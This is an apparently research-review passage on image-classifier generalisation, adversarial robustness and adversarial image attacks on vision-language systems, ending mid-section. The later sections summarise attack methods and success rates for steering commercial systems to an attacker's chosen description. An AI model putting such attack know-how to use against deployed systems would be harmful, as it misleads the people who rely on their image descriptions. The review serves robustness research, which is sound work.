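Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the original test's pictures. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the definition of a class with a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to the class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

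Each grid also contained at least six images from the original test, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For every class they drew ten new photographs with a similar spread of frequencies, and they removed mislabelled ones by hand. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs. The table gives top-1 accuracy for four of the networks.

| Network | Original test | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
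|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5L (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress in the field. The lower figure is also below the 94.9% scored by the annotator who served as the human baseline for the 2015 claim of human-level accuracy, although that annotator labelled different photographs.

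Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because a sample of 10,000 images has an uncertainty of at most about one point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to the same old test images. In that case the later networks should have gained less on new photographs than on old ones. They gained more:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

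Each extra point on the old test thus came with 1.11 points on the new one, and the networks kept nearly the same ranking. On a similar new test for CIFAR-10, each extra point came with 1.69. Recht and colleagues conclude that the progress was real, though they cannot rule out that tuning to the old images lowered every network's accuracy on the new ones by the same amount.

They also describe the slopes as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy. I think a simple model in the same paper supports a more modest reading, in which more accurate networks lose fewer points for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network labels the photograph correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation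 σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A test with a higher average difficulty and the same spread of difficulty lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every network. Accuracy itself falls more in the middle of the scale than near the top. A shift of 0.35 lowers an accuracy of 50% to 36%, a loss of 14 points, but lowers 90% to 82%, a loss of 8.

The published accuracies fit this pattern well. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, AlexNet loses 0.32, VGG-19 loses 0.35 and PNASNet-5L loses 0.36. The CIFAR-10 networks listed in the paper lose between 0.42 and 0.47, whether their original accuracy was 86% or 98%. By this measure, the more accurate networks handled the harder photographs no better. Recht and colleagues offer the model only to illustrate how such a line could arise, so the choice of scale is open to dispute.

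Small differences in how people select the photographs can change accuracy substantially. Recht and colleagues drew two further tests from the same pool of candidates. When they required every image to have a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently selected images per class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three new tests contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The selection frequencies are also rough estimates, each based on about ten workers, so the new images may not match the old ones exactly.

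All of these networks date from 2018 or earlier. The most accurate ordinary network in VanillaBench scores 91.0% on the original test. For that score, the straight line predicts about 81% on ImageNetV2, a gap of about 10 points, and a shift of 0.35 predicts about 84%, a gap of about 7 points. Both predictions are extrapolations, and a newer network may not follow the old pattern.

### Five people take both tests

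The new photographs might be harder for people too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing networks with five of the paper's authors, who trained for the task.

They first corrected the scoring. Three of the five spent three months reviewing every answer that 72 networks had given on 40,683 images from the old and new tests, and marked each one right or wrong. An image could therefore have several correct labels, and about 18% of the original test images did. Under this scoring, which the paper calls multi-label accuracy, an answer is correct if it matches any of the image's correct labels.

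All five then practised on other ImageNet photographs, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the classes. For the final test, each person labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs in random order, and could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The labelling took about 36 hours per person. The table shows multi-label accuracy in per cent, for all classes and for the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

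| Labeller or network | All, original | All, ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
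| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

FixRes, the best network, was trained on a billion Instagram images and was about as accurate as the people on the original test. Person E beat it by 1.8 points. If the two were equally accurate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.037, according to a paired test. This is modest evidence that E is more accurate, because E was the best of five people.

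On the new photographs, the people's scores stayed within one point of their old ones, while the three networks in the table lost 5 to 8 points. All five people then scored higher than FixRes, although A's lead of 1.5 points could be due to chance. On objects alone, the best person led by about 4 points on the old photographs and 11 on the new ones.

The people and the networks also had trouble with different photographs. All five people failed on the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on the same 27 images, 19 of which show objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two images, both of dogs, are in both groups.

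Five researchers with months of practice do not represent people in general, and three of them had already reviewed the test images. Those three waited six months to forget the answers. The other two, D and E, had never seen the images, and their scores were just as stable, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. This measure also depends less on expertise than raw accuracy does, because it compares each person's scores on new and old photographs. As Shankar and colleagues point out, researchers still need to test whether untrained people's scores are equally stable.

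### Mistakes that people accept

Multi-label scoring helps networks because some of their apparent mistakes are reasonable answers. Stock and Cisse (2017) measured this more directly in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. They showed each misclassified image and the network's answer to five Mechanical Turk workers, and asked whether that class was relevant to the picture. The answer counted as correct if at least four workers said yes.

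| Network | Official top-1 error | Error after human review |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% |

ResNet-101's top-5 error fell from the official 6.44% to 1.94%, and Stock and Cisse concluded that ImageNet was almost solved by this measure.

The method favours the networks in two ways. Workers reviewed only the answers the benchmark had marked wrong, so the error rate could only fall. Agreeing that "wing" is relevant to a picture of an airliner is also easier than choosing "wing" unprompted. Shankar and colleagues reviewed both correct and incorrect answers, and switching from top-1 to multi-label scoring raised accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, compared with 13.2 for ResNet-101 here.

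Better labels also explain only part of the gap between the two ImageNet tests. Networks lose about 11 points in top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2, and they still lose 5 to 8 points under multi-label scoring.

Stock and Cisse applied the same objection to adversarial examples. They attacked photographs from 20 classes with up to ten small gradient steps, which cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. When workers judged the answers, the error rate under attack fell from 92.04% to 76.78%. Some attacks had switched the answer to something else in the picture. One changed "jeep" to "ambulance" for a vehicle with a red cross on it.

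Human review thus removed about 58% of the network's ordinary errors but only 17% of its errors under attack. Generous labelling can bring a network close to human accuracy on unaltered photographs while most of its adversarial examples remain.

### Household objects at odd angles

ImageNetV2 matches ImageNet as closely as its makers could manage. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, wanted photographs that didn't show objects in ImageNet's usual angles and settings. People who share pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a suitable room, and a network can learn to rely on that.

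They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects at home. A phone app described an object and gave random instructions for each picture:

- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- one of 50 rotations of the object
- a view from above, from the side or at 45 degrees

An outline on the camera screen showed how to line the object up. Apart from rough sketches of forks and spoons, the app showed no pictures of the object, because an example might have led people to choose objects that looked like it. The researchers checked all 95,824 photographs and discarded nearly half, many of which showed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The final set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes. It has no training images, and its licence forbids training a network on the test images.

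Six networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, scored 40 to 45 points lower on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet than on ImageNet itself. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap stayed large. The objects in ObjectNet are mostly centred and in full view, which ought to make the task easier.

Borji (2020) argued in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* that clutter causes part of the drop. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas a photograph of a kitchen shows many. He drew a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

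Borji's networks scored lower on whole photographs than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code he did not have, so the gain over their published scores was smaller, about 10 to 15 points. He estimated that even a gain of 30 points over those scores would leave a gap of at least 15. He agreed that networks do much worse on ObjectNet, and also found some wrong labels and objects that people can barely recognise.

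The box helps the network by locating the object. People seem not to need this help. Borji cites a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues in which people named the objects in a scene with about 95% accuracy. That task is more forgiving than choosing one label from a fixed list, so the figure is only a rough guide to how far people outperform networks.

### Photographs selected because a network failed

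In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched for photographs that networks get wrong. Despite the paper's title, these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody has altered them. The collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes for which a mistake would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and avoided similar pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

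The selection worked as follows.

1. Download many photographs of each class from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. Run two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and discard the photograph if either version labels any crop correctly.
3. Discard it as well if either version gives the correct class a confidence above 15%.
4. Keep at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx.
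5. Choose clear photographs of a single class by hand.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs, filtered them to a shortlist of 1,452, and kept 80. The networks' errors on the remaining pictures suggest what they rely on. ResNet-50 classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin, and classified a black and white dragonfly as a skunk. In a series of frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction jumped between unrelated classes.

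DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs in ImageNet-A, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary networks usually get more than 90% right on the standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Different networks evidently share many mistakes on natural photographs, much as they share some weaknesses to transfer attacks.

The 2% accuracy doesn't measure how often such failures happen. A network that failed on one photograph in a million could still score zero on a collection built this way, if the researchers had enough photographs to search. The dragonfly numbers don't give a failure rate either, because Hendrycks and colleagues could have chosen hundreds more from the shortlist.

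The score also depends heavily on which network did the filtering. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 networks and found that those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, every further point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The 2% therefore describes networks about as accurate as ResNet-50, and more accurate ones closed the gap quickly. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which were not filtered by a network's mistakes, the initial drops were smaller but progress was slower.

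Hendrycks and colleagues defend their collection partly on security grounds. An attacker who may submit any picture can imitate a photograph that networks are known to get wrong, without computing a perturbation. They also mention earlier work in which researchers printed flat pictures and three-dimensional objects that fool classifiers. The researchers designed these objects to cause mistakes, so although the photographs of them are unaltered, this is closer to an ordinary attack than to ImageNet-A.

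### Whether the two kinds of failure go together

People classify new photographs more accurately than networks do. Those who expect adversarial examples to fade as accuracy rises can therefore argue that the networks known to have them have not yet matched people outside the benchmark, and so are not evidence of what happens when a network does. This argument succeeds only if whatever closes the gap on ordinary photographs also removes adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the two are connected.

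They begin by separating robustness from accuracy. Suppose one network falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 networks trained without any robustness measure, so that β predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the old one. The effective robustness of a network f is

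ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. A network with ρ = 0 does exactly as well as its standard accuracy predicts.

They computed the same kind of score for PGD attacks, with L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and L2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. Among networks that used a robustness measure or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For image corruptions such as noise and blur, it was 0.24. Unusually good resistance to attacks was therefore almost useless for predicting how a network would handle the new photographs.

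The near-zero correlation is less striking because few networks rose far above the curve on natural photographs, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities hardly varies. Among the more accurate networks, one of the best exceeded the accuracy predicted by the curve by only 2.1 points. A link could still emerge if future networks vary more in how far they rise above the curve.

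In direct tests, adversarial training helped little, if at all, on new photographs. Recht and colleagues tried an adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 test, and it fell almost exactly on the line relating old and new test accuracy for ordinary networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 against ten-step PGD, which raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 1.31% to 2.69% but lowered its accuracy on standard photographs of the same classes from 89.22% to 81.88%. Training with random noise alone raised ImageNet-A accuracy to 2.13%.

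Taori and colleagues got a different result with video. They used two collections of short clips in which neighbouring frames look alike to people, and compared a network's accuracy on one frame from each clip with its accuracy on the worst of the frames around it. Like an attack, this test looks for the worst case among similar images, but it uses only frames that a camera recorded. Adversarially trained networks beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other.

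Yet these networks were often a worse choice in practice. ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than those without it in one collection, and 0.7 points less accurate in the other. Their accuracy dropped less between frames, but it was lower to begin with.

The clearest benefit appeared on the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above its predicted accuracy and 5.7 points above the same network without adversarial training. Robustness to attacks can evidently help with some changes in the pictures, but not with those in ImageNetV2. Results on the visible alterations that Zimmerli and colleagues tried on 36 models cannot substitute for results on ImageNetV2, since Taori and colleagues found no artificial alteration that consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

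Training on more data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. A network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of the data, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

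No network in the study came close to eliminating the drop in accuracy on natural photographs, so the results cannot show whether a network without that drop would also resist attacks. There is little reason to assume it would, because accuracy on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, like accuracy on ImageNet, is an average over ordinary photographs.

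## Tests on current vision-language systems

Most of the networks tested on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet learned from the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. Vision-language systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude learned from far larger collections of pictures and text, and they describe a photograph in sentences instead of choosing from 1,000 labels. If systems become less vulnerable to adversarial examples as they become more capable, vision-language systems should be less vulnerable than the ImageNet networks.

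### From pixels to a sentence

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes how a typical system turns an image into text.

1. An image encoder, often a vision transformer, converts the photograph into lists of numbers that represent its content.
2. A projection module translates these numbers into the form in which the language model represents words.
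3. The language model combines them with the user's question and writes an answer.

The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the image's pixels. In one example, a slight alteration to a photograph of a military tank led Granite-Vision, an open system, to describe an ambulance. The alteration had changed the encoder's output, and the language model wrote a sensible sentence from it.

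In the four open systems that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. A developer could therefore make such a system much more capable by improving the language model, without making the encoder any harder to fool. However, a language model with broad knowledge of the world might detect that a picture makes no sense. These systems are a fair but rough test of whether capability helps against adversarial examples. There is no single accuracy score for ranking them, so a newer version number has to stand in for higher accuracy.

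### Attacks with full access to open systems

Anyone can download the open systems, so Zini and colleagues could run white-box attacks on them. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and computed gradients through the encoder alone. One version of the attack was designed to make the system describe a different, randomly chosen photograph, and the other to produce any wrong description. To judge whether an attack had worked, they used a separate language model to compare one-sentence descriptions. The table gives success rates for a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255.

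| System | Steered to a chosen description | Any wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 93.0% |

Attacks could almost never make Phi-3.5-Vision give a chosen description, but they could easily make it give a wrong one. A low success rate for targeted attacks therefore does not mean that a system still describes the photograph correctly. The attacks in the commercial studies below all aim for a chosen description, so their success rates may understate how often the system's answer is wrong.

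The perturbation limit here is more than three times the 4/255 usually used on ImageNet. A one-sentence description can also change without becoming wrong, so the judging model may have counted some correct answers as failures. The four systems are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Attacks on commercial systems

Outsiders cannot access the weights of closed systems, so they rely on transfer attacks. In most recent attacks of this kind, the attacker alters a photograph until several freely available encoders represent it much like an unrelated target photograph, then sends it to the closed system. The attack works if that system's encoder also represents the altered photograph much like the target.

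Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested adversarial images on ten commercial systems, at least four of which also have openly available weights. They altered 1,000 photographs from an earlier attack competition, changing each pixel's colour values by at most 16/255 of their full range (the L-infinity limit). Each system described both the altered photograph and the target photograph, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

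The paper's attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, ranging from 62.3% (MiMo V2.5) to 85.7% (Grok 4.3) across the ten systems. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. In one example, several systems described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a person in bed with cats. Some of the systems are less advanced than their names suggest. "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, a small version, and the paper's list of models has Grok 4.1 instead of 4.3.

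Another test in the same paper relies less on scoring by a language model, which is open to dispute. Nie and colleagues took 300 photographs from a collection of questions and answers about pictures and asked six of the systems the questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected one fell from 50.3% on the original photographs to 12.1% on the altered ones. Exact matching is a strict standard, as the low score on the original photographs shows, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

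The budget is a more serious problem when comparing these results with those for ImageNet classifiers. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on six systems.

| Budget | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of six systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

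The results for single systems at the two smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of about 100 photographs. If so, each result could be off by about 10 points. The average success rate still falls steeply as the budget shrinks, and would presumably be lower at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, than at 8/255. Undefended ImageNet classifiers fail on most photographs at 4/255, but under white-box attacks, which are much stronger.

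The noise may also be visible. The attack changed each pixel value by an average of about 9 of the 255 brightness steps at 16/255, and about 6 at 8/255. Such changes can appear as grain or blotches on smooth areas such as sky. Nie and colleagues call the changes imperceptible based on measures of their size and example pictures, but did not show the images to a group of people.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report attack success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their attack first covers parts of a photograph and records how a system's description changes, to find the regions that most affect it. The 97% comes from running this search on the target system itself, while running it only on an open system gave up to 93%. Both figures are maxima, so the typical rate is lower, but they suggest that an attacker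 does not need much access to a closed system.

### Newer versions against older ones

Tests of old and new versions on the same images give the most direct evidence on whether better systems resist attacks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, tested two versions each of GPT, Gemini and Claude. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs, a budget of 16/255 and the same kind of similarity score. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for two earlier attacks, M-Attack and MPCAttack, and for their own, PRAF-Attack.

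| System | M-Attack, score above 0.5 | MPCAttack, score above 0.5 | PRAF-Attack, score above 0.5 | PRAF-Attack, score above 0.7 | PRAF-Attack, score above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 87.9 | 92.5 | 73.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0 | 38.3 | 60.8 | 31.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9 | 62.5 | 70.2 | 41.3 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 41.9 | 9.0 |
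| Claude 4.7 | 52.7 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 49.6 | 9.5 |

GPT-5.4 was much harder to steer than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 was somewhat harder to steer than Gemini 2.5, but Claude 4.7 was easier to steer than Claude 4.6. The Claude versions differed by 7 points across 1,000 photographs, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and all six attacks that worked more than occasionally did better on the newer version. Even GPT-5.4, the most resistant system, gave the attacker's description for well over half of the photographs. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the Gemini and Claude models it tested, so differences between their versions could partly be due to size.

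The required score greatly affects the success rates but seldom changes their order. On the judge's scale, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or detail. Above 0.7, the core meaning also agrees. With 0.7 as the threshold, PRAF-Attack succeeded on about a third of the photographs for GPT-5.4 and half for Claude 4.7. Requiring more than 0.9 is probably too strict, because two accurate one-sentence descriptions of the same photograph could easily score less.

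Making the language model larger seems to protect very little against adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues attacked two sizes of the open system Qwen2.5-VL, and PRAF-Attack succeeded on 86.0% of photographs for the version with 7 billion parameters and 85.9% for the one with 72 billion. The success rates of four other attacks were also within 3 points across the two sizes. According to Zini and colleagues, the largest version has the same image encoder as the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters, so the 7-billion version presumably has it too. If so, a language model about ten times as large did almost nothing to correct the encoder's errors under attack.

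A commercial service may also resist an attack because of how it prepares images. When Wang and colleagues compressed the altered photographs as JPEG files before giving them to four open systems, PRAF-Attack's average success rate fell from 88.6% to 70.1%. A newer service that compresses or resizes images differently could look more robust without having a better encoder.

A more basic difficulty is that the success of a transfer attack depends both on how fragile the target is and on how closely it resembles the models on which the attacker computed the change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many transfer attacks under the same conditions, computing the changes on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and testing them on a vision transformer. A simple iterative attack fooled the transformer on 7.5% of photographs,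 while a more elaborate one fooled the same transformer on 46.3%. On the ResNet-50 itself, where the attacker had full access, the simple attack succeeded 99.6% of the time.

The results for GPT-5.4 depend just as heavily on the attack. In a study by Nie and colleagues, seven attacks with the same budget succeeded on between 1.8% and 77.2% of the photographs. The highest figure comes from their own attack and is 16 points above the 60.8% that PRAF-Attack achieved on GPT-5.4 in another study. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because four earlier attacks tested in both scored 5 to 10 points higher in Nie and colleagues' study. But this difference explains only part of the gap, so a stronger attack has probably already reduced GPT-5.4's advantage over GPT-4o.

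The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 may reflect greater robustness, or GPT-5.4's encoder may have less in common with the freely available ones. Only a white-box attack could distinguish between these explanations, and only the developer, who holds the weights, can run one. White-box results for successive versions at several perturbation budgets, including 4/255, would be much stronger evidence than any transfer test.

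### Longer reasoning

Many recent systems can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might help with adversarial examples if a system used the extra steps to check its description against the details of the picture. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Neither the attack's success rate nor the similarity to the target fell consistently as effort increased.

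On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high-effort reasoning. In one example, the attack failed when GPT-5.5 answered directly, but the model gave the attacker's description after high-effort reasoning. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not a reliable defence and can make the errors worse.

The claim that reasoning makes errors worse has weaker support. The paper does not state how many photographs this test used, and a 6-point rise could easily be chance in a sample of 100, though probably not in one of 1,000. A safer conclusion is that high reasoning effort did not protect GPT-5.5, since the attack still succeeded on most of the photographs.

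A likely reason is that the reasoning starts from the encoder's output. If the encoder represents a butterfly as a person in bed, further reasoning may only elaborate on that scene. Some systems gave signs that something was wrong with a picture. Seed 2.0, a small ByteDance model, described one altered photograph as distorted and glitched, but still named the boats from the attacker's target. It was also the hardest to steer of the 24 systems in the study, with attacks succeeding 49.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer to recovering the original in another case, where the attacker wanted a photograph of a toy fire engine to be described as geese on water. The model described a surreal composite of a duck and a colourful, toy-like structure.

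## Experiments on people shown altered images

There is some reason to doubt that people are immune to adversarial examples, since several of the mathematical arguments apply to any classifier and people also make mistakes on noisy photographs. People are still the usual example of a visual system that is both accurate and immune, because they have no trouble with the pictures that fool classifiers. This is also why the classifiers' errors look absurd.

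Human immunity to adversarial examples is hard to test because researchers cannot compute a gradient for a brain. They have to rely on transfer attacks, which use images altered to fool a model. As with closed commercial systems, a failed attack may mean that human vision is robust or only that the attack does not suit it.

The experiments also measure three different effects, which are easy to confuse:

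- A bias in forced choices. Participants have to pick one of two answers or pictures, and they pick the one the attack favours slightly more often than chance. They may still know perfectly well what the photograph shows.
- Lower accuracy under brief viewing. Participants who glimpse a picture for a fraction of a second name the wrong object more often. A longer look may correct the mistake.
- A stable change in the object a person sees. Participants with enough time to look report a different object from the one in the original photograph.

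Only the stable change resembles what happens to a classifier. But even a small bias would show that the perturbations are more than noise to people.

### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their attack to transfer as well as possible. They computed each perturbation on ten networks, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on details people cannot see. They limited the change to any pixel value to 32/255 of its full range (an L-infinity limit), which is eight times the usual 4/255 and large enough for people to notice.

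The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. The short exposure leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, so the brain should work more like a network that processes an image in a single pass. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

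Any visible noise could make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same size and texture, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the object. It changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped version succeeded against them 57% to 89% of the time.

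People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, where a case is one participant judging one pair of classes.

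The flipped control has a weakness, because a perturbation that follows the outline of a cat may hide the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the flipped version would hide them less. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks. These pictures had a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40/255. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not explain a preference for "dog" over "cat". Participants chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

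The experiment shows lower accuracy under brief viewing and a bias in forced choices. Elsayed and colleagues believed that the mistakes would disappear with more viewing time, but their only evidence was an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider and an invitation to readers to look at the examples. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% without it, so some of the effect remained. The researchers suggest that the perturbation may have covered up useful parts of the picture, which would be ordinary damage to the image rather than a weakness that people share with classifiers.

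If a longer look does remove most mistakes, feedback in the brain may make people more robust, or people may have other weaknesses that researchers cannot find by attacking single-pass networks. Elsayed and colleagues mention both explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their experiment.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues also used much smaller perturbations, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. They expected people to name the object correctly if asked, so they showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. The table describes three versions of the experiment, with the result averaged over four budgets.

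| The two pictures | Question | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more like a cat to networks, and one altered to look less like a cat | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| A photograph of something else altered towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
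| A photograph altered towards "cat", and the same photograph altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

In the cat-only version, people could have been choosing the sharper picture. In the version with the mirrored control, they could have been responding to visible distortion, although a further test suggested they were not. The version with two target classes is the most convincing, because people's choice between the same two pictures changed with the question, which sharpness or distortion alone cannot explain. However, participants might have to answer an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

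The bias is real but tiny. At a budget of 2/255, participants in the two-target version chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the attack did so 85.3% of the time when given the same kind of choice. Each person judged 96 pairs, or about 24 per budget if the budgets came up equally often. At 52%, that is 12.5 choices in the predicted direction instead of the 12 expected by chance, so the bias is visible only across hundreds of people.

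When participants classified altered pictures one at a time, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16/255. The experiment therefore shows a bias in forced choices but no stable change in what people see. It refutes the claim that small perturbations have no effect on people, but not the more practical claim that people still recognise the object.

Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks and vision transformers with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). When people saw images altered by each kind of network side by side, they more often chose the transformers' image as the one resembling the target class. The transformers' perturbations followed edges more closely, and this was weakly correlated with people's choices. Apparently, networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ in how much their weaknesses overlap with people's.

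### Guessing a network's label for a meaningless pattern

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict the label a network gives to an image that fools it. Most of their experiments used fooling images, which are artificial patterns that a network confidently labels as an object such as a bagel or a pinwheel. These patterns have no correct label, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Other experiments used altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces.

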